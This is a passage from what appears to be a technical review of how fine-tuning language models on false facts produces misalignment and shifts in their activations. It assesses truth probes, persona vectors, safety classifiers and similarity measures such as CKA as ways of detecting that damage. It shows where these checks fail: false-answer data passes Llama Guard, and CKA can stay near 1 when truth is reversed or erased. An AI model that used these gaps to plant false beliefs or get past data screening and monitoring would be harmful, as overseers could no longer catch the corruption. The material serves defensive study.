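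The explanation seems to predict the wrong result when we apply the probe measure to the first experiment. The probe was least able to separate truth from falsehood in the models trained on the most wrong answers. This should mean that little of the true belief survived and that these models were the least misaligned, but they were the most misaligned. Probe drift might account for some of the blurring, and the experiments score the probe differently. Even so, "internal inconsistency" is loose enough to cover both probe results that conflict with the multiple-choice answers and results that match them.

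The correlations could also arise because claims that the original model strongly disbelieves tend to sound more absurd, so an assistant that states them looks more like a liar or a joker. Betley and colleagues' hypothesis about perceived intent would predict more misalignment from such data, whether or not the model still disbelieves the claims after training.

Comparing the two kinds of false answer is more informative because the claim stays the same. But the instructions behind the answers differ in attitude as well as in how believable they make the claim. Some of that attitude may have passed into the answers, as might have happened with GPT-4o's prompted answers. The control has a similar weakness because its two prompts differ in more than the truth of the claim. The printed instruction for true answers expresses complete confidence, while the one for instructed-false answers tells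 the model to be incorrect.

Surviving belief may not be the only cause of the misalignment. At the same probe margin, instructed-false models tended to be more misaligned than immersive ones. Something else about the answers must matter too, unless the probe measures belief too crudely to capture the difference.

A better test would change the belief after the misalignment has appeared. Researchers could train models on the instructed-false answers, then use SDF to make some of them believe the claim. Misalignment should fall in those models if continued disbelief causes it, but fall less if the cause was the intent the model perceived during training. The other models would need the same amount of training on unrelated documents, since further harmless training can itself reduce misalignment.

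### Screening false data before training

Ordinary content filters would not have caught these datasets. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues screened the false answers about seven of the facts with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and with GPT-4o as a judge of harm. The table shows the share of answers each one flagged.

| Training data | Llama Guard | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (most-flagged set) | 2.25% | 1.25% |
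| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Llama Guard's flags partly reflect the subject, since it flags nearly half of the prudent financial advice. A classifier that counts words distinguished instructed answers from immersive ones with 89.3% accuracy, but with only 59.6% accuracy, not far above chance, on a fact it hadn't been trained on.

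The researchers ran each dataset through the model before fine-tuning, projected the activations onto eight persona vectors, and subtracted the result for the dataset's true control. Both kinds of false answer scored higher than the controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The two kinds had similar scores even though training on the instructed answers caused more misalignment, so the scores did not indicate how much harm training on each would do.

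The abstract's claim that persona vectors cannot distinguish the two kinds of false answer is slightly too strong. The instructed answers scored higher on the sycophancy vector for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this vector picked up the obedient tone of the instruction, so it might not work on falsehoods from another source. The instructed answers tended to score lower on the evil vector.

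In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism all rose with the level within each domain. But the domains started from different baselines, and across all 20 datasets the dishonesty score had a correlation of only 0.05 with misalignment, so no single dishonesty threshold would have worked. Machiavellianism had a stronger correlation, 0.78, but it was one of eight traits tested and would need checking on new datasets.

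Subtracting a true control also requires a correct version of the same data. Developers screening newly collected text usually don't have one, which makes it hard to tell whether falsehood or subject matter caused a high dishonesty score.

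## How activation similarity is measured and what it can miss

Truth probes and persona vectors each measure one chosen property in a model's activations. A similarity measure compares two models' activations as a whole and needs no labels, so it could detect an effect of false training data that nobody thought to look for. But the score only shows how much the activations differ, not what the difference is about.

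### Four measures

To compare two models, a researcher runs both on the same $n$ prompts and saves one activation per prompt, always from the same layer and token. Let $x_i$ be the first model's activation on prompt $i$, and $y_i$ the second model's.

Cosine similarity compares the two activations for a single prompt:

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the activation vectors, not their lengths. Researchers usually average it over a set of prompts. It is informative for two models fine-tuned from the same starting model, because their activations still use roughly the same directions. Two separately pretrained models might encode the same information along different directions and have a cosine similarity near zero.

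The mean activation difference is a vector rather than a score:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - x_i)$$

Researchers can compare its direction with a truth direction or a persona vector. It misses any change that cancels out across the prompts.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the models arrange the prompts relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a measure for neural networks, adapting an older statistic. The first step is centering, which subtracts each model's average activation. The second is to take the dot product of every pair of centered activations within each model, which gives an $n \times n$ table of similarities between prompts. CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables, treated as long lists of numbers. If the centered activations are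 the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, this equals

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA doesn't change when all of a model's activations are rotated, reflected, multiplied by the same number or shifted by the same amount. Rotation and reflection leave the model's table unchanged, multiplication only rescales it, and centering removes the shift. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the measure to be unaffected by rotation and reflection partly because two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order. They did not want it to be unaffected by every reversible linear change, and they proved that such a measure can't distinguish between representations once each activation has at least as many numbers as there are prompts.

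A nearest-neighbour variant, CKNNA, counts only pairs of prompts that are close together in both models. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, a study of forgetting during fine-tuning, give formulas for both versions. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables of similarities,

$$A(K, L) = \sum_{i \ne j} \alpha_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}, \qquad \text{CKNNA} = \frac{A(K, L)}{\sqrt{A(K, K)\,A(L, L)}}$$

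Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is 1 if prompt $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of prompt $i$ in both models, and 0 otherwise. With centered activations, CKNNA does not detect the four changes that CKA misses, or most changes in how distant groups of prompts relate to each other.

### A worked example with four prompts

Suppose each activation consists of only two numbers. The first encodes the topic of a statement, 10 for France and −10 for Japan. The second encodes truth, 1 for true and −1 for false. One true and one false statement about each country give the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The table shows how different changes to these activations from training affect each measure.

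| Change in the trained model | Mean cosine | Mean difference | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse every truth value | 0.980 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Set every truth value to zero | 0.995 | (0, 0) | 0.99995 |
| Turn one false statement true | 0.995 | (0, 0.5) | 0.99995 |
| Add (0, 5) to every activation | 0.90 | (0, 5) | 1 |
| Rotate every activation by 90° | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Add (0, 100) to one true statement | 0.80 | (0, 25) | 0.37 |

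In the first row, the trained model encodes every true statement as false and every false one as true. This is a reflection, so CKA stays at exactly 1. Each cosine is $(100 - 1)/101 \approx 0.980$, which a researcher could easily mistake for a trivial difference. The mean difference is zero because the true statements move by (0, −2) and the false ones by (0, 2). Calculating the mean difference separately for true and false statements would reveal the reversal, but that requires truth labels.

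Erasing truth altogether barely changes CKA or the cosine, and both scores are the same, to the precision shown, as when the model's classification of a single statement changes. A researcher therefore couldn't use either score to distinguish a model that had adopted one falsehood from one that had lost the distinction between truth and falsehood. CKNNA with $k = 1$ doesn't help, because it is exactly 1 whether truth is reversed or erased. In both cases, each statement's nearest neighbour is the other statement about the same country. CKNNA might do better with many statements per country, if the true ones were each other's nearest neighbours before training and mixed with the false ones afterwards.

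Adding (0, 5) to every activation lowers the cosine far more than reversing truth does, although true and false statements remain just as far apart. The mean difference equals this shift exactly. Some researchers center the activations before calculating the cosine, as in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, which would give a cosine of 1 here.

The last row has the lowest CKA in the table, but its truth values are intact, so a probe that uses the second number would still classify all four statements correctly. In this example, completely reversing the truth values still gives a perfect CKA.

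### Why large features dominate CKA

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA can also be written in terms of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i^X \lambda_j^Y \left(u_i^X \cdot u_j^Y\right)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

$\lambda_i^X$ is the amount of variation along the first model's component $i$, and $u_i^X$ is the vector of the prompts' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. In the example, $\lambda$ is 400 for topic and 4 for truth. The formula multiplies the two models' $\lambda$ values for each component, so topic contributes $400^2 = 160{,}000$ and truth contributes $4^2 = 16$. The topic values are ten times as large as the truth values but count ten thousand times as much. If the truth values were 5 and −5 instead of 1 and −1, erasing them would still lower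 CKA only to 0.970.

Kornblith and colleagues gave large components more weight because these tend to be similar in networks trained from different random starting points, and because networks learn along them first. But training on a false claim about one capital city is unlikely to alter the largest components of activations on general text.

CKA also responds weakly to small changes of any kind. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares attention patterns to detect whether one model derives from another, gives the bound

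$$1 - \text{CKA} \le 2\varepsilon^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change in the table of similarities, relative to the original table. Because $\varepsilon$ is squared, halving a change cuts the largest possible drop to a quarter. Erasing truth in the example changes the table by 1%, so CKA can fall by at most 0.0002, and it actually falls by 0.00005. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a similar result for the effect of system prompts and treats it as useful robustness. For a study of false training data it is a handicap, since the effect of interest may well be small.

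### Tests against known changes

Kornblith and colleagues originally argued for CKA by showing that it could match layers across networks. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting points, then used each similarity measure to find the layer in one network most similar to a given layer in another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for directions along which two sets of activations correlate. CKA's advantage was less clear in transformers, where every measure they tried passed the test.

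Matching layers requires a measure to pick up large differences, such as those between layer 3 and layer 8. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether measures also detect the loss of useful information. They took activations from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted principal components, starting with the smallest. They counted a deletion as detectable once the measured difference from the original activations exceeded the average difference between BERT models trained with different random seeds. They also tracked how accurately a probe could tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, compared with 50% for guessing.

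The table shows their results for CKA, a weighted form of CCA, and Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance rotates one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The last two columns show the rank correlation between the differences each measure found and differences in probe accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then | Correlation, deletion | Correlation, layer depth |
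|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| Weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.870 | 0.829 |

CKA did not detect the deletion until the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. CKA was the best of the three measures at tracking differences between layers, but these results make it a poor choice for detecting the loss of a small feature. Erasing a model's representation of truth would probably be a loss of that kind.

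Procrustes distance does somewhat better in the four-prompt example. Erasing truth from the activations gives a distance of 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is about a hundred times the drop in CKA when both are put on the same scale. But it also ignores reflections, so reversing every truth value gives a distance of zero.

None of the measures did well on a harder benchmark. Ding and colleagues compared 100 smaller BERT models with different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds to test whether differences in their activations tracked differences in accuracy on unusual test questions. The rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.24. Models can evidently behave differently on unfamiliar questions without any of these measures clearly reflecting it.

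More recent evaluations use a similar design. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, checks whether the measures' scores track differences in accuracy between models that differ only in their random seed. It also tests the measures on models built to differ in known ways. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses this benchmark to evaluate a newer measure, and notes that ReSi mostly examines the last hidden layer because its activations feed directly into the model's predictions. A measure that does well there might do worse in the middle layers, where researchers often fit truth probes.

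### Low scores without lost information

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues studied the opposite error, where CKA falls although nothing useful has changed. They drew 10,000 random points from each of two neighbouring cubes in a 1,000-dimensional space, then moved one cube away from the other. The points within each cube kept their relative positions and the cubes remained separate, but CKA between the original and shifted points quickly fell below 0.2.

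Shifting an image classifier's activations for all pictures of one category had the same effect. CKA dropped towards zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Training on false text could cause a similar shift. If a model came to encode all sentences in the style of its training documents as a distinct group, CKA might fall sharply even if the model still separated true from false sentences as before.

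Even one prompt can have this effect. Davari and colleagues derived the value that CKA approaches as part of the data moves further and further away. For one prompt out of $n$, all with activations of similar length, it comes to about

$$\text{CKA} \to \frac{\sqrt{D}}{n - 1}$$

where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions along which the original activations vary. In the four-prompt example the limit is 0.34. With 10,000 prompts and 25 effective dimensions it is 0.0005. The prompt has to move very far for this to happen, and with real activations Davari and colleagues needed distances in the thousands.

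Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce chosen CKA values while keeping their outputs nearly the same. The original image classifier was 85.9% accurate. Raising the similarity between all pairs of layers left accuracy at 85.5%, and lowering it left accuracy at 85.4%. They also made the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree. Ordinary training doesn't aim at a CKA value, so the experiment shows only that such changes are possible. Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that some of the changes they describe may not occur in many applications. They recommend using several measures and plotting the activations.

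*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports both centered cosine and CKA for each layer. A low cosine with a CKA near 1 suggests that training mainly rotated the activations. A low CKA means that the relations between inputs have changed in some sense, but a few displaced inputs could be responsible, so the paper goes too far in calling it definitive evidence of a fundamental change. Checking the cosine for each prompt, not only the average, would help to find those inputs.

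### How prompts, tokens and layers set the result

The choice of prompts determines which features vary, and so which ones dominate the score. Prompts on many topics produce a lot of variation unrelated to truth. If all the prompts in the example were about France, centering would remove the topic and only truth would vary. Real prompts about one topic still differ in wording and length, but a change in the truth feature should be easier to detect when little else varies. Averaging can also hide rare effects. If one prompt in a thousand has a cosine of 0.5 and the rest have a cosine of 1, the mean is 0.9995, so target claims, unrelated claims and ordinary text need separate scores.

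Similarities between inputs can inflate CKA. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared first-layer activations for 20 pictures. Two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version had a CKA of 0.95. The random networks scored so high because similar pictures produce similar activations in almost any network. When Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of each network's similarity table that could be predicted from similarities between the pictures, the scores fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the related pair. The correction helped mainly in the early layers. In the deepest layers, the corrected score also failed to distinguish related networks from random ones.

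Using too few prompts also pushes CKA towards 1, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns. For two unrelated sets of purely random activations with $d$ numbers each, the expected score is roughly

$$\frac{d}{d + n}$$

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) can overstate similarity when there are too few prompts. If each model's activations contain 2,000 numbers per prompt, two models with nothing in common score 0.95 on 100 prompts and 0.09 on 20,000. The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a debiased version of CKA corrects for it. In tests on image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed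 30,000. CKA can also understate similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can bring CKA close to zero.

The measured similarity also depends on which token's activations are compared. At the word "is" in "The capital of France is Berlin", the model has not yet processed "Berlin", so the activation can't encode whether the sentence is true. If every prompt begins with "The", the first activation is the same for all of them, and centering reduces them all to zero. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares a model's activations under two sets of instructions and uses only the tokens of the question, because the instructions differ. For a study of truth, the last word or the full stop is a more natural choice, since Marks and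 Tegmark found evidence that models represent truth there.

Scores also vary by layer. Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier trained normally, one trained on random labels, and one with no training. The models' early layers had fairly high CKA scores with each other even though their features were very different. A high score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same things. Low scores can also mislead if a researcher searches across layers for them. A model with 36 layers gives 36 chances to find an unusually low score, so the researcher should choose the layer in advance or apply the same search to the control models.

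### What a drop must exceed

Suppose CKA between a starting model and its falsely trained version is 0.93. Like a test score, this number means little without at least two matched controls, which are truthfully trained models that differ only in their random seeds.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, show how comparing random seeds helps to interpret a drop in similarity. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the later layers, the fine-tuned model's activations were very unlike those in any layer of the original, but two models fine-tuned with different seeds had similar activations in those layers. This suggests that the change came from the task rather than from chance. They trained for up to 10,000 steps on every task because the amount of training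 can affect similarity.

For false training data, the basic comparison is

$$\Delta = \overline{S(T_i, T_j)} - \overline{S(T_i, F_j)}, \qquad i \ne j$$

where $S$ is the similarity score, $T_i$ is the model trained on true text with seed $i$, $F_j$ is the one trained on false text with seed $j$, and the bars denote averages over pairs. A positive $\Delta$ means that changing the text from true to false made a larger difference than changing the seed alone. Both averages should use pairs with different seeds. Two models with the same seed usually process their training examples in the same order, which could make them more alike and hide an effect of falsehood.

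If falsely trained models differ from each other as much as they differ from truthfully trained ones, the false text may have made their activations more variable without moving them in a consistent direction.

A convincing result also requires enough models. A permutation test shuffles the labels "true" and "false" among the models and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. Six models can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the clearest possible difference would arise by chance one time in ten. Four models of each kind can be grouped in 35 ways, which lowers that chance to about 3%. More prompts can't make up for too few models, because they only measure the same models more precisely. Ding and colleagues also caution that the usual significance tests aren't valid for models that share a pretraining seed. Models fine-tuned from one starting model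 share all of their pretraining, so a result from them might not hold for another starting model.

These controls address false alarms, but a measure like CKA is just as likely to miss a real effect. To check for this, a researcher could borrow from Ding and colleagues' deletion test and, before comparing any trained models, remove the truth direction from the starting model's activations and calculate CKA between the altered and original activations. If the removal lowers CKA by 0.00005 while a change of seed lowers it by 0.01, CKA on those prompts could not detect even the complete loss of that direction. A score near 1 after false training would then be no evidence that the model still separates truth from falsehood.

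## Comparisons of activations after training on true and false text

When researchers compare the activations of models trained on true and false text, the training usually differs in other ways too, often in subject, format or amount. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of falsehood only to the extent that the researchers held other factors constant.

### High similarity despite flipped answers

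Churina and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the activations of clean Qwen2.5 models with those of versions trained on false passages. Similarity stayed high across the layers, even though the models preferred the false answer on more than half of the items when at least 90% of their training passages were false. The researchers conclude that training reorganised a small part of the network and left most of its representations in place.

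CKA fell noticeably in the earliest and last layers, while the middle layers were more stable. These drops appeared at all four shares of false passages, including 10%, where few answers flipped. Much of the drop therefore probably came from continued training on short articles and posts, whether true or false. The CKA comparison doesn't include a model trained only on true passages, which would help settle this.

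The drop in the earliest layers was much larger at 100% false passages than at the lower shares. This could be an effect of falsehood, but models trained on 90% and 100% false passages behaved much alike, and Churina and colleagues describe the effect on answers as nearly saturated at 90%. If the early-layer change produced the false answers, we would expect their answers to differ more. A corpus without true passages is also less varied, because every question in it has only one answer, and that alone might change the early layers.

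Interventions on the 3-billion-parameter model suggest that late layers matter more than early ones. Patching an early layer barely changed the model's preference between answers, while patching layers 29 to 36 changed it most. When the researchers ablated attention heads one at a time, a small group of late heads had the largest effects. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, some influential heads were as early as layer 1. These experiments changed activations only at the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed early-layer changes at other tokens.

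Across the 52 questions, the larger model's starting log-likelihood difference had a correlation of −0.74 with the gain from patching. A more negative starting value means a stronger preference for the false answer, so gains tended to be larger where that preference was stronger, though those questions also had more room for improvement. This seems to contradict the researchers' conclusion that patching worked less well on strongly held false answers.

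The logit lens and CKA give different results for the early layers. Under the logit lens, these layers looked stable at every share of false passages, but some of the largest drops in CKA occurred there. Both results could be right, because the lens measures only which answer word an activation favours, and early layers seldom hold information in that form. CKA responds to any change in how the model represents inputs relative to one another, including changes in how it encodes informal phrases from social media posts.

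The high overall scores are also weak evidence that little changed. Each activation in the 3-billion-weight model has about 2,000 numbers, and there were only 52 questions. With so few inputs, CKA is biased upward, and two unrelated sets of random activations would have an expected score of about 0.97 without a correction. The published scores are averages over questions, so the researchers may have calculated CKA separately for each question, using its tokens as the inputs. For a question of 20 tokens, the random score would be about 0.99. The bias is smaller for real activations, but interpreting the scores still requires a baseline from unrelated models or from models trained with different seeds.

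A truth probe would be a more direct test. In the abstract of a 2025 version of the work, Churina and colleagues describe fitting linear probes before and after continued pretraining to find the layers and heads where truth-related features had changed.

### Wrong outputs, typing errors and bad grammar

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares each model trained on damaged examples with one fine-tuned on the undamaged versions. The researchers trained GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They damaged 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples by replacing the correct output with a wrong one, adding typing errors to about 10% of the input's words, or adding grammatical errors to about 15%.

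The table gives test scores for the two larger models when 40% of the examples were damaged. The scores are accuracy for reviews, F1 for questions, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translations.

| Task and model | Clean | Wrong outputs | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
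| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong outputs lowered CKA more than typing or grammar errors did for every task and model, including translation, where the scores in the table hardly fell. The early layers generally stayed similar and the later ones changed more, except in Qwen2's translation model. Most of the task information that probes and the logit lens detected was also in the later layers.

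Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to find layers where a model's representations shift sharply before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed those layers most, and the pattern was consistent across tasks for a given model. The location of a change may therefore depend more on the model than on the training text, so damage in later layers doesn't indicate that the text was false.

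CKA between clean models with different random seeds was at least 0.890. The study compares this with scores under noise of 0.11 to 0.42. A change of seed is very unlikely to explain scores that low. Using too few inputs can't explain them either, since that would raise CKA.

However, this baseline covers only clean models. When the researchers flipped 40% of the review labels, Llama-2's accuracy was 95.7% with one seed, 83.5% with another and 27.2% with a third, which is worse than guessing between the two labels. The corresponding clean models all scored about 94%. Noisy models might differ from one another as much as they differ from clean ones, so the study also needs CKA scores between noisy models. Without them, a low CKA score between a clean and a noisy model could reflect one unstable run more than a consistent effect of wrong labels.

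Flipping 40% of the labels reduced GPT-2's accuracy on reviews to 75.5% when the researchers chose influential examples to flip, but only to 82.3% when they chose examples at random. This comparison appears in an appendix, while the main results contain the lower figure. Errors that occur by chance may therefore do less damage, and perhaps change activations less, than the main results suggest.

### Why CKA detected wrong labels

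The review task helps explain why CKA could fall so far here but stay high in the continued-pretraining experiment. When 40% of the labels are flipped, the loss is lowest if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. A model trained on clean labels might give it 0.99. In that case, flipping the labels would lower the log odds of the correct label from about 4.6 to 0.4, so the last layer would have to separate positive and negative reviews only about a tenth as strongly.

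Sentiment is probably one of the largest sources of variation in the activations of a model trained to classify reviews. Suppose it accounts for 100 units of variation in the clean model, and an unrelated feature such as review length accounts for 10. If the separation between positive and negative reviews shrinks by a factor of about 11 in the noisy model, sentiment's variation falls to 0.8, because variation depends on the square of the separation. Even if the variation from review length stays the same, CKA falls to about 0.18, because sentiment, which dominated the clean model's activations, contributes very little to the noisy model's.

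A false claim about one capital city is unlikely to weaken such a dominant feature. So if CKA drops more after training on wrong review labels than after training on false facts, that doesn't show that the labels damaged the model's knowledge more.

The same calculation may explain why activations changed even when the predicted label didn't. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 still predicts it, but with much less confidence than before. In the last layer of the Qwen2 review model with 40% wrong labels, CKA with the clean model was 0.612 for reviews whose predictions stayed the same, and 0.260 for reviews whose predictions changed. In Llama-2's question-answering model, however, CKA was slightly higher for inputs whose predictions changed, across several layers and noise levels.

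These wrong outputs aren't misinformation, because they don't consistently support any particular false claim. In the translation task, for example, "Swimming at night is dangerous" was translated into a French sentence meaning "It's strawberry season", which isn't a false claim about swimming.

The comparison with typing and grammar errors is also uneven. The loss covered only the output tokens, so the wrong outputs changed the training targets, while the typing and grammar errors changed only the inputs. A fairer comparison would put both wrong and misspelled answers in the output. The current results show that errors in the targets matter more than mild errors in the inputs, but not necessarily that false text matters more than messy text.

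### Traces of the training subject in unrelated text

An activation difference has a direction that researchers can try to interpret, unlike a CKA score. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference reveals what a model was finetuned on, even when the original and finetuned models process unrelated text.

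Researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. They subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then averaged the differences across samples for each position. The first few tokens contain little information about a text's subject, so a difference that persists across thousands of samples is probably a constant shift in the fine-tuned model's activations.

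To interpret the difference, they used Patchscope. They inserted the difference at the last token of a short prompt of repeated words and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. For a Gemma model trained on false documents about cakes, the predictions included "Culinary". They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model wrote about a cake-baking method instead.

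The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, of which 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The rest were trained on harmful advice, number sequences that made a model favor cats, or a word-guessing game. Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the type of training and the original model.

### What an automated investigator learned

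A reader who knows what the models trained on can easily read too much into a list of suggestive words. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the results to an investigator program based on GPT-5, without telling it what the training data was. The program could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. The table compares the program with a version that could only question the models and read sample answers.

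| Information available | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation results clearly helped, but a grade of 2 is a modest standard. To earn it on a model trained on false facts, the program only had to identify the core topic, such as advice on baking cakes. A higher grade required specific claims, such as baking at 450 °F. The 91% success rate mostly shows that the activation differences reveal the subject of the training. It doesn't show that they reveal whether any claims were false, or which ones.

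Training on harmful advice left a somewhat more specific trace in the activations. In three of six such models, the program recognised misaligned training data or odd behaviour from the activation results alone. For one model, it identified a preference for risky investments with high returns. Recklessness like this is apparent in the model's text, whereas a false baking temperature, such as 450 °F instead of 350 °F, is apparent only to a reader who knows how to bake a cake.

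### Whether true documents would leave the same trace

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always representing something about cakes, even before the text mentions them. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's.

This replacement raised the loss on the synthetic documents in all three models tested, so the constant shift helped the models predict those documents. It lowered the loss on ordinary text for the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma model's loss rose slightly, but replacing other directions had comparable effects, so that increase is weak evidence about this shift.

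This explanation also applies to true documents. Thousands of true documents about baking cakes at 350 °F would also make it useful for a model to represent cakes all the time. The word-guessing models support this expectation, since their training left readable traces without including false facts. Training on particular domains left weaker traces that the researchers could still partly detect, while broader chat training left little or no trace.

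The main experiments don't include a model trained on true documents about the same subjects, so this remains a prediction. The direct test would train one model on true cake documents and another on false ones, then subtract the first model's activations from the second's. This should largely remove the effect of the shared subject. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a similar true control when they screened datasets with persona vectors.

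Any remaining direction could count as evidence of falsehood only if the two sets of documents also matched in wording and in how predictable they were to the starting model.

The documents' subject can also obscure other changes from training. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison using the base model from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of all the chat training as well as the false documents. The investigator program identified the false documents' subject about as well as before. If a developer compared two successive versions of a model, a narrow set of documents added near the end of training could dominate the average difference, whether those documents were true or false.

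### Diluting the false documents

False text in a real training set usually appears among documents on many other subjects. To imitate this, Minder and colleagues kept the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of synthetic and ordinary texts, the investigator program's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting.

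Mixing in ordinary text also weakened belief in the false facts. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the trace on unrelated text to the baseline and noticeably weakened belief. Belief declined much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore keep much of its belief in a false claim after the trace has become hard to read.

Slocum and colleagues successfully implanted false claims by training on equal numbers of synthetic documents and ordinary web pages. The investigator program failed at about that proportion, so a missing trace is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a falsehood. To detect such a belief, a researcher would probably have to run the models on statements about the claim itself.

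Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the trace and belief in the false facts. Adding ordinary text makes the training data more varied but also increases the total amount of training. Replacing some ordinary texts with others on a single new subject, while keeping the total fixed, would separate these two effects.

### Weaker separation of true and false statements

A truth probe measures a more relevant property than the overall similarity of activations or the subject that a constant shift in them represents. The forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes probe tests on Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, trained on synthetic documents about false claims. The tests measure whether the distinction between general true and false statements weakens after this training.

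The table shows the gap between the probe's scores for true and false statements in the 8-billion-parameter model. A gap of 1 would mean that the probe scored every true statement 1 and every false statement 0.

| Further training | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Synthetic documents about false facts | 0.67–0.78 |
| Neutral and truthful dialogue | 0.88–0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.75 |

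The results for dialogue suggest that further training doesn't always reduce the gap. But training on mathematics, which wasn't meant to teach falsehoods, reduced it about as much as training on false facts did. The drop after training on false facts is therefore not good evidence that falsehood was the cause. The false documents and the mathematics may simply have changed the model's activations more than the dialogue did.

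A better control would be synthetic documents of the same kinds that present true facts, because dialogue differs from a false news article or recipe in format and subject as well as truth. If training on true documents also reduced the gap to about 0.7, the document format or the narrow subject would be the more likely cause. If the gap stayed at 0.88, falsehood would become a much stronger explanation, although the results for mathematics would still need explaining.

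The probes were refitted after training, so a rotation of the truth direction shouldn't by itself reduce the gap. But the gap can shrink without true and false statements becoming harder to tell apart. Suppose the average scores are 0.94 for true statements and 0.06 for false ones, and later become 0.86 and 0.14. The gap falls from 0.88 to 0.72, but every true statement could still score higher than every false one, and the AUC would then stay at 1. Reporting AUC alongside the gap would show whether the two groups overlap more or are only closer together.

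### Beliefs near the implanted claim

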